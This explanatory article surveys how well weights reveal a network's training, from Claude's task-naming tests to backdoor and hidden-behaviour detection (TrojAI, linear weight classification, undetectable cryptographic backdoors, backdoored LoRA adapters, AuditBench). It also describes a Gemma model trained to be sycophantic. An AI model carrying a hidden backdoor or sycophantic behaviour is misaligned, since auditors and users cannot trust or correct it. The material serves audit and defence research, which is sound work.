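Kundu trained new networks, wrote the grading rules before each experiment began, and tested Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the networks played Atari games using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen image. All four had 128 inputs and 18 outputs, so these sizes showed only that the game was an Atari game, which was information already in the prompt. Memory bytes have no positions on a board, so these networks also lacked the map that had made the earlier games easy.

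Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right in all five attempts for Pong, all five for Freeway and four of five for Breakout, but in none of the five for Ms. Pac-Man. Kundu gives a 95% interval of 48% to 85%, which treats the attempts as independent. Because there was only one network per game, the result is better described as three games recognised and one missed.

For Freeway, a game about crossing a road, Claude noticed that every action involving "up" had a positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it found the few input bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to memory addresses it remembered. Hobbyists and researchers have publicly documented, for example, that byte 99 in Breakout holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu counts finding the important bytes as reading the weights and naming them as recall. In the Ms. Pac-Man network, Claude also found the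 important bytes but remembered no memory map that fitted them.

The permutation control adds little evidence that Claude followed the computation. Claude was right in six of eight attempts on networks with reordered hidden units, about the same as before. Each line of the prompt lists all the weights leaving one input, so the reordering only changes the order of numbers within a first-layer line, and anyone looking for lines with large numbers will find the same ones. The control therefore only rules out dependence on the arbitrary order of the hidden units.

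Kundu's next experiment shows how badly a network's interface can mislead Claude. The four networks had learned four standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). To hide the differences in shape, Kundu added unused inputs and spare actions until every network had eight inputs and four outputs, which is LunarLander's normal interface. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, including all seven for the actual LunarLander network.

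Claude recognised LunarLander in all seven attempts with the original network, but in none of seven after Kundu padded all four networks to ten inputs and five outputs. Testing only the original network would have made recognition look perfect. The new shape matched another public benchmark, a multi-agent game, which Claude named in 21 of the 28 attempts on padded networks. Across both versions, 47 of 56 answers named the benchmark whose shape matched the network's.

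The weights did contain evidence against these answers. In the first version, the padding made two pairs of outputs in the CartPole network nearly identical. Claude noticed the pairs every time, but interpreted them as the spacecraft's two side engines. The second version contained an even better clue. For a weight that leaves an input, the slope of the loss is

> slope = value of the input × slope for the unit's sum

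An unused input is always zero, so its weights receive no updates and keep their starting values. In one attempt, Claude used this to count six active inputs and correctly identified Acrobot. In the second version, all seven answers that mentioned padding or unused inputs were right, and the other 21 were wrong. Claude could evidently use the weights when it looked for unused inputs, but it usually relied on the familiar shape instead.

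Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks in Kundu's study. By default, PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, draws the starting weights of a layer with n inputs from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. For eight inputs the limits are ±0.354, and a first layer with no weight outside this range looks untrained. This control shows that Claude doesn't just name a task whatever the weights are. But in the same experiment it called almost every trained network "LunarLander", so recognising that a network has been trained is much easier than recognising what it was trained for.

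### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

Language models can default to familiar answers as well as familiar shapes. Kundu repeated the test on three image generators, one each for circles, squares and triangles. Claude named the shape correctly in nine of 15 attempts. Counting attempts on permuted networks, it described handwritten digits, a common choice for small image generators, in 11 of 21, including every attempt on the circle network. In one of the circle attempts, it noted that the strongest units seemed to trace a ring but answered "digits".

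Claude defaulted to one answer even more strongly with language models. Kundu trained one on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English. Claude received only the middle layers, without the parts that connect numbers to characters, and could analyse them in Python but not run them. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts. Its calculations suggested roughly 75 to 100 distinct characters for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two, but it decided that both ranges fitted English.

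Ahmed found a way to distinguish the structure Claude sees in the weights from the names Claude gives it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in a standard order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. In networks trained on it, the last-layer weights tend to separate the two groups. Claude read one such network and named all ten classes in the right positions, but acknowledged that the weights show "which outputs pair up, but not which member is which".

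Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change what the network can do. Claude found the split at the new positions, so it had read the last layer correctly. But it kept using the standard list of names, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, for instance taking automobile and truck for deer and horse. Following a wheel-like feature from the pixels to the output would have given the right answer whatever the order of the outputs.

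Ahmed shuffled the values within each array, which left the network unable to classify anything. Claude still gave the right answer, CIFAR-10, although its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. It correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but did not notice that the weights had been scrambled. It said that its guess relied partly on how common the dataset is.

The most revealing case is a network trained on SAT-6, a collection of satellite images with six kinds of land cover. Claude said with 70% confidence that the pictures showed animals. It correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, which is trees, but it called that output "frog". It also found that outputs 1 and 3 were closely related and called them cat and dog, but they are buildings and roads. The network was 99.57% accurate, so poor training cannot explain these errors.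 Ahmed's prompt did not ask for a famous dataset in this case, so it did not push Claude towards CIFAR-10.

Claude was much better at arithmetic on the first and last layers. For networks trained on KMNIST, a collection of Japanese characters, it worked out that the pictures were greyscale even though the prompt described them as colour. With greyscale pictures, such as those in some of Eilertsen and colleagues' datasets, training never changes the differences between the colour channels' weights. Each first-layer unit here has 27 inputs, which limits the starting weights to ±1/√27 and the difference between two channels to 2/√27, or 0.385. No difference exceeded that limit, but the same was true of two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food, whose weights had barely changed during training. The evidence for greyscale was therefore weaker than it looked. Claude then wrongly identified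 the dataset as MNIST, a better-known collection of digits.

Claude also estimated how long one network had trained. Batch normalisation keeps a running variance that starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each update, so after three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Claude found values near 0.729 and correctly inferred that the network had trained for about three steps.

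Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with knowledge of familiar datasets and does not trace how signals pass through the network. The evidence that it does not trace signals is indirect. Claude reported reading the outer layers closely and sampling the middle, but a model's account of its reasoning may be inaccurate, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader. Most tests were run only once. Claude had clues beyond the network's shape, because with the same wording and interface it described CIFAR-10 networks as trained on colour photographs and a KMNIST network as trained on grey strokes.

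### Brain recordings and the right baseline

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) trained nine networks to classify EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each network had 2,730 weights, and three networks were trained on each of three tasks: telling open eyes from closed eyes, left-fist from right-fist movements, and movements of both fists from movements of both feet. A language model without tools received the weights and had to assign probabilities to six candidate tasks, three real and three decoys, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

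| Reader | Weights withheld (8 runs) | Weights without electrode names (18 runs) | Weights with electrode names (18 runs) | Control networks (8 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4% | 22% | 33% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 11% | 0% | 12% |

The best score was 33%. The control networks show why it should not be judged against chance, which is half as high, or against the same model's score without weights, which is one eighth as high. Two of these networks had random weights and two had been trained on shuffled labels, so there was no task to find. Varam and colleagues scored each answer about them against all three real tasks and averaged the results, so any real task scored one third and a decoy scored zero. GLM-5.3's score of 29% therefore means it chose a real task in seven of eight runs.

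GLM-5.3 scored 33% on the trained networks. A model that always picked a real task, without knowing which one fitted, would score the same if the 18 runs were divided equally among the tasks. Something in the fuller prompts other than a learned task must have led GLM-5.3 to avoid the decoys. Withholding the weights would not have revealed this, because in that condition it chose a real task in only one of eight runs.

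Claude usually recognised the public dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then chose the dataset's best-known task regardless of the weights. It got four of 18 answers right, about what guessing would produce, since chance accuracy of 17% would give three.

The weights may still contain the information despite these results. A meta-classifier trained on many such EEG networks might succeed where an untrained reader failed, but nobody has reported training one. The networks themselves were only 68% to 83% accurate on two-way choices, so their weights may reflect the tasks weakly.

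### Structure that Claude did find

Claude did much better on questions about parts of a network than on questions about the network's training data. Kundu also asked Claude to find the copying heads in the three language models it had judged to be English. A head is a component that selects which earlier characters to use, and a copying head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current character and predicts whatever followed it. Kundu identified these heads independently by running the full models.

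Each model had one clear copying head among its 24 heads, and Claude's answer included it in all 15 attempts. This was partly because Claude often named several heads, including four of the six in the last layer of the Python model. But in every attempt, each head it named had a higher measured copying score than any head it left out. Someone who already knew that copying heads are in the last layer, and randomly picked four heads there in the Python model, one in the Japanese model and three in the English model, would get the highest-scoring heads in all three models only once in 15 × 6 × 20 = 1,800 tries. A default answer cannot explain Claude's result, because the right head was different in each model.

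Claude multiplied the weight matrices of pairs of heads to see whether one passes the right information to the other, a technique that interpretability researchers had published in 2021. The technique was not in the prompt, so Claude must have selected it and applied it correctly itself.

The task in Kundu's last reading test was to identify which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Both versions in a pair started from the same model and learned from the same questions in the same order, but were trained to give different answers. This made the task easier, because there were few other differences between them. Claude, which could calculate with the weights but not run the models, chose correctly in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed all four in the original study.

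The six correct answers came from only three pairs, and the two attempts on each pair named the same head as the source of the behaviour. Kundu therefore considers it fairer to count three correct answers. Guessing between two options would get all three right with a probability of 1/2³ = 0.125, compared with 1/2⁶ = 0.016 for six, so the result could easily be luck.

Claude's method makes the result more convincing than the p-value alone does, but also narrower. Claude calculated how strongly each head would copy answer labels such as "B" or "3" to the output, and chose the model that copied them more strongly. It could do this because Kundu had supplied the table that connects words to numbers. It is unclear whether Astra had that table. The honest models were no better than chance at the multiple-choice questions, so Claude was comparing a model that copies the user with one that does hardly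 anything useful with those questions. The prompt also specified which behaviour to look for.

### A language model trained to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, went back to training on example networks but still used a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read the weights. Their target networks were tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. A small trained layer converted each row of a weight matrix into the kind of internal signal that the language model normally receives for a word, so the weights were not entered as printed digits. A tag identified the matrix.

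The language model was first trained to predict a target network's output for a given input. On the basic operation, a weighted sum of inputs, its accuracy stayed near 10%, the chance level, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. When it had to predict the output of a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that used only the block's input and ignored its weights would have scored 45.1%, so the language model had found a way to answer without reading the weights.

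Kabra and colleagues solved this by having the language model perform five multiplications by weight matrices, one at a time, while ordinary code did everything else, including combining the results. Together, the model and code predicted the outputs of unseen networks with 99.0% accuracy. This shows that a language model can learn to extract numbers from weights accurately, but not that it understands what the network is for. A few lines of code could do the same multiplications exactly.

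In the second part of the study, Kabra and colleagues trained the model on questions closer to those the general-purpose models were asked. There were 17 types of question about a network, such as whether it had been trained, whether it had dead neurons (units that never respond) and how large certain weights were. The training set of roughly 4,400 networks included many with deliberate defects, but none with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

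They then combined the answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score and tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. For the simplest kind of backdoor, the score had a 0.93 probability of ranking a backdoored network above a clean one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Across a mixture of four kinds, the probability was 0.81. A hand-made statistic did slightly better than the trained model on the simplest kind in that mixture (0.93 against 0.89), but fell to 0.45 on a fainter version, where the model scored 0.77.

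Learning to simulate networks did not help with these questions overall. A model that started with the skills from the first part scored 0.73 on the mixture, and one that started without them scored 0.81. The first model did better on the simplest backdoors (0.97 versus 0.89) but much worse on two other kinds. Calculating a network's outputs and judging whether its weights look unusual are evidently different skills.

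Neither part tests whether a language model can identify a training task. All the target networks learned arbitrary assignments of tokens to ten classes, so there was no meaningful category such as "church" or "golf ball" to name. The questions concern measurable properties of the weights, and the language model learns how weights relate to answers from the 4,400 training networks, much as Naive Bayes did from the LeNet-5 networks. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller classifier with the same training would do as well as a language model.

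## Finding hidden training, and what an auditor may conclude

An auditor usually wants to know whether someone trained a network to do something that its description leaves out, and seldom needs to pick one harmless task from a list of ten. Backdoors, also called trojans, are the best-studied case of such hidden training. Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor unless the test inputs include its trigger. The weights are the same whether or not the input contains the trigger, and researchers have been looking for backdoors in them for years. The suspicion score of Kabra and colleagues is a recent method for doing this.

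### Clean and backdoored copies of five machines

The *MLDS* collection, built by John Clemens, has two versions of each of its five simple machines. In the second version, a particular sequence of three commands makes the network invert its next three outputs. For each machine, Clemens trained six ordinary classifiers on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks and tested them on 200 of each. Guessing gives 50%:

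| Machine | Naive Bayes | AdaBoost | Random forest | Multilayer perceptron | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleDirect | 100% | 99% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 81% |
| EightBit | 99% | 94% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| SimpleXOR | 99% | 94% | 91% | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| Parity | 61% | 69% | 71% | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| SingleInvert | 55% | 48% | 52% | 53% | 52% | 49% |

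(AdaBoost builds classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong.)

Naive Bayes is almost perfect on three machines, but its 55% on SingleInvert may be chance. With 400 test networks, the standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points, so 55% is two standard deviations above chance. A guesser would do at least that well 2.6% of the time, which would pass the usual 5% threshold if this were the only comparison. But the table has 30 comparisons, and among 30 independent guessers, at least one would reach 55% slightly more than half the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 30, and a classifier then needs 230 correct answers, or 57.5%. The six scores for SingleInvert average 51.5%, so there is no good evidence that any of these classifiers could detect that backdoor.

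The 61% on Parity is different. A guesser would match it about seven times in a million, so it easily survives the correction.

As with logistic regression on the LeNet-5 networks, the failure on SingleInvert doesn't mean the weights contain no traces. An auditor who ran one of these classifiers and found no traces would learn almost nothing about the network.

The successes may also come from detecting longer training rather than the backdoor itself. Every network trained until its loss fell below 0.00001, and the backdoored version has an extra rule to learn, so it may have needed more epochs. A classifier that recognised only longer training would then score well here, but it would wrongly flag backdoor-free networks that had trained for a long time. The collection includes each network's number of epochs, so anyone could check how well that number alone predicts the label.

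### An outlier in the last layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that needs no labelled networks. It applies to image classifiers in which a trigger makes the network assign any picture to one target class. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and training pushes each row towards the features of the pictures with that label. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures from every other class and labels them as the target, so training pushes the target's row towards the features of those pictures too. With ReLU these features are never negative, so the target's row should end up with an unusually high average weight.

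The test statistic compares the highest average with the next one:

> Q = (highest row average − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If five rows average −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.08 (invented figures), Q is 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.7, and the fifth class looks suspicious.

Fields and colleagues tested 502 clean and 174 backdoored networks of varied design. With a threshold of 0.38, they missed 2% of the backdoors triggered by a small coloured patch and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean networks. Backdoors triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. For these, the article's text gives 2% missed and 9% false alarms, but one of its tables lists 16% missed at the same false-alarm rate. They also chose the thresholds using the same networks on which they measured the error rates, which makes those rates somewhat optimistic.

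Because the test compares classes with one another, it can't be applied to a network with a single output, such as the church detectors.

### Linear weight classification

Other detectors learn from labelled examples, as the LeNet-5 meta-classifiers did. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a weighted sum of a network's weights could separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Their method is logistic regression with careful preparation:

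1. Take clean and backdoored networks of one architecture. If they all descend from one pretrained model, subtract its weights, so that only the changes made by later training remain.
2. Divide each array by its standard deviation, which puts large and small changes on the same scale.
3. If the networks started from random weights, sort the numbers in each array by size, so that the order of the hidden units no longer matters.
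4. Train a separate classifier on each array, and keep the 25 arrays that best separate held-out networks.
5. Within those arrays, test every number on its own and keep the 1,000 that best distinguish the two classes.
6. Fit logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers, with a penalty on large coefficients.

Subtracting the pretrained model has no effect on its own, since it shifts each column by a constant. It helps because step 2 then scales the changes instead of the full weights.

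Sorting lets a linear classifier use the spread of the weights. In the earlier example, where logistic regression failed on two interchangeable weights, sorting turns every task A network into (−1, 1) and every task B network into (−2, 2), so a threshold of 1.5 on the second number separates the two tasks.

Huster and colleagues scored detectors by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a backdoored network above a clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On image networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. On networks fine-tuned from a pretrained model, where positions already correspond, sorting lowered the AUC, from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design. Both results fit the symmetry argument about interchangeable weights.

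There are exceptions. Without sorting, the AUC was 1.00 for CIFAR-100 networks, and 1.00 and 0.89 for two sets of game-playing agents, even though all of these had started from random weights. The informative parameters may be ones that permuting hidden units doesn't move, such as output biases, or the random starts may not have been independent.

The same preparation is worth trying on the LeNet-5 collection. If logistic regression's accuracy rose well above 10% after sorting, the order of the units would account for much of its original failure.

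### Results by round

Most of these tests come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. In each round, teams received labelled networks and submitted detectors, which the US standards institute NIST ran on networks that the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), has AUCs for linear weight classification, for classifiers trained on summary statistics of the weights, and for methods that run the network:

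| Round | Networks | Linear weight classification | Weight statistics | Methods that run the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
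| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The last column mostly contains trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that makes the network switch its answer. (The method used in rounds 14 and 16 instead measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to its inputs.)

Linear weight classification did very well in four of its six rounds with very little adjustment, while most competing methods were tailored to each round. It failed completely in round 13, where the hidden networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and other properties. Huster and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive to major changes of this kind. But a new trigger alone does not necessarily make the method fail. In a smaller experiment, they trained the detector on networks with one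 trigger and tested it on networks with another, and the AUC with sorting was still between 0.83 and 1.00.

In Round 9, the problem was too few training networks. The 210 networks were divided among nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. Even after Huster and colleagues added networks from the test set, the average AUC on a further set was only 0.77. They estimate that the method needs about 50 labelled networks per architecture.

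Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in round 3 but poorly on the networks of rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors became more general with each round, so poor transfer between rounds can be reduced. Network size is a harder problem. For a fixed dataset and trigger, detection by weight statistics got worse as the networks grew, probably because a large network with an easy task has many spare weights across which a backdoor can be thinly spread. Larger networks also give the detector more columns to overfit, so the two effects are hard to separate.

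Nobody can fully explain what these detectors respond to. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored networks to have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. The average weight sizes of backdoored and clean networks overlapped almost completely, but a random forest given the size of each array separately was right 64% of the time.

### When backdoors are rare, most alarms are false

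Test sets in this field are often half clean and half backdoored, but backdoored models make up a smaller share of a public library. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about 16% of the models it flags have a backdoor. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that share falls to about 2%.

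In general,

> odds that an alarm is right = (bad models / clean models) × (share of bad models caught / false-alarm rate)

so an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by 95/5 = 19, whatever they were before. Here are the same calculations for the detector of Fields and colleagues, using the less favourable figure for photo filters:

| Detector | Bad models caught | False alarms | Alarms right if half are bad | If 1 in 100 is bad | If 1 in 1,000 is bad |
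|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 5% | 95% | 16% | 2% |
| Last-layer test, patch triggers | 98% | 3.8% | 96% | 21% | 2.5% |
| Last-layer test, filter triggers | 84% | 9% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |

A detector can get a perfect test score and still raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarised each language-model adapter by 20 numbers, such as how much of the change to a layer lies in its strongest direction. Logistic regression then separated 50 clean from 50 backdoored adapters without error for each of three base models. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 clean adapters. If 1 adapter in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 2% of that detector's alarms would be right. The test adapters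 also had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on a different trigger.

If 1 model in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.1% for half of all alarms to be right. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

Task labels have the same difficulty. Kurtenbach and Shamir's Naive Bayes classifier is 72% accurate. If its errors are spread evenly, it calls 3.1% of other networks church detectors. If someone used it to look for church detectors among networks where only 1 in 1,000 is one, about 2% of the networks it picked out would have been trained on churches.

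Some false alarms are also hard to classify. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a clean network learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit them much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a network would have found a real vulnerability that nobody planted, so an auditor shouldn't treat the vulnerability as evidence of sabotage.

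### What an audit needs besides accuracy

Detectors that learn from examples need labelled networks that resemble the audited one. A laboratory can train hundreds or thousands of LeNet-5 networks or small adapters, but nobody can train thousands of frontier models, or even the 50 that linear weight classification requires. Reese and colleagues built all their language-model rounds by fine-tuning existing models, because training even small ones from scratch took too much computation, and they list models with more than seven billion weights as a gap in their work. A developer could fine-tune one frontier model many times, with and without a planted behaviour. These versions would help detect behaviour added by similar fine-tuning, but not behaviour already in the original model.

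The true answer must also be among the labels. A detector whose only labels are "clean" and "backdoored" has no label for a model that always pursues an undisclosed goal, without any trigger. Similarly, a classifier of training tasks cannot identify a task missing from its list. It should at least be able to abstain, and its developers should test this on networks that fit none of the labels.

A high AUC shows that a detector ranks models well, but an auditor with a single model needs a probability rather than a ranking. TrojAI at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues found that many early detectors gave the right answer with badly calibrated probabilities, and teams learned to clip extreme values to limit the penalty. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure, but AUC doesn't measure calibration, which an auditor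 still needs. In round 16, linear weight classification had an AUC of 0.89 and a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same cross-entropy a detector would get by answering "50%" every time.

All these results assume that the developer isn't trying to defeat the audit. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that their attacker does not adapt to the detector. Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient detector, even one with access to all the weights.

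*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that comparable protection against reconstruction is impossible for one common kind of backdoor, in which the attacker installs the rule for recognising triggers only by labelling training examples. The attacker's training program must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, the defender could reconstruct the backdoors that the attacker could install.

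This is of limited help to an auditor who has just received an unfamiliar model, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger and the auditor has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor from detecting that one exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

### Running the model, or comparing it with its base

An auditor with white-box access can also run the model, record its activations, or compare it with the model it came from.

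Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew, and it scored 0.93 in the round where linear weight classification failed. It needs far more computation per model and can work poorly on large or complicated triggers. But if it succeeds, the auditor has a trigger that anyone can test on the model. That is more useful in a dispute than a weight classifier's output, which is only a score that a developer can reasonably contest.

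An auditor who can compare a model with its base model does not need labelled networks. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned language model, takes the strongest directions of the difference in each layer, and uses them to monitor the fine-tuned model. These directions are meant to correspond to the main abilities added by fine-tuning, so a person can investigate them without a list of candidate tasks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing activations instead of weights can reveal fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Both methods need the right base model, which is easy to get for a public adapter. For a frontier model, an outside auditor would have to ask the developer for an earlier version.

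More access to a model doesn't guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questions a model over several turns and then has to identify the behaviour, using the tools the experimenters provide. Some tools examine the model's internals, while others only send it prompts. The agents succeeded most often with prompt-based tools that organised the questioning for them.

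This result casts some doubt on the idea that reading weights is the natural way to find hidden training, though the comparison somewhat favours prompting. The agents could succeed with prompts only because the hidden behaviours were discoverable in conversation, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger may never appear there. Even so, anyone proposing a weight-based audit of a language model should compare it with asking the model many well-chosen questions.

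### Weight classifiers as a cheap first check

The best argument for weight classifiers is that they are fast and can be used where other methods can't. Reese and colleagues give running times for seven TrojAI rounds. In six of them, the detector based on weight statistics processed all the models in under 50 minutes, but Round 13 took 34 hours. The detector doesn't need test data or a guess about the trigger.

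*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. Generating an image to test an adapter could be illegal, and adapters' descriptions are unreliable. Of the 63,288 public adapters surveyed, only 21% came with detailed training records.

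They could not train or test on harmful adapters either, so they used harmless ones, with the apparent age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in. From each layer they took the strongest direction in which the adapter changes the output, ignoring how strong the change is. A classifier using these directions distinguished children, young people and adults with an AUC of 0.993. It also distinguished seven broader kinds of content with an AUC of 0.976, which fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the labels. The age result is more convincing because all the faces came from one collection, while the seven kinds of content came from different collections that may differ in picture quality or composition.

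Africa and colleagues also ran a control that most work on training tasks lacks. They had varied the training settings at random, and they tried to predict those settings from the same directions. The AUCs were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, so these directions contain much more information about the pictures than about how the training was run.

The classifier has been tested only on the stand-in, not on the real target. It would probably classify an adapter trained on ordinary family portraits as child-related, and such adapters are presumably far more common than criminal ones. A flag could justify a closer look but would be far from enough for an accusation.

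Even a mediocre detector can save a lot of work as a first check. In a collection of 100,000 adapters, 100 of them bad, the detector from the worked example flags 5,090, including 95 of the bad ones, so a slower method has to examine only about 5% of the collection. If that method has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves 340 flagged adapters, of which 90 are bad. That is 27% of those flagged, up from 2% after the first check. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar combination, with weight analysis first and trigger inversion to confirm. The errors may not be independent, though, since a natural trojan could set off both methods.

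The reply is that the five bad adapters that pass in the example are unlikely to be a random sample of the bad ones. A detector trained on known backdoors is most likely to miss unfamiliar ones, which an auditor has most reason to worry about. If a platform labels everything that passed as "checked", users may trust those five adapters more than they would have without screening.

The platform also cannot easily find out how many bad adapters it has missed. If five of the 94,910 that passed are bad, it would have to examine more than 12,000 of them with a perfect method to have an even chance of finding one. Mixing adapters with known backdoors into the queue would take much less work, but it would measure the miss rate only for backdoors that the auditors already know how to make.
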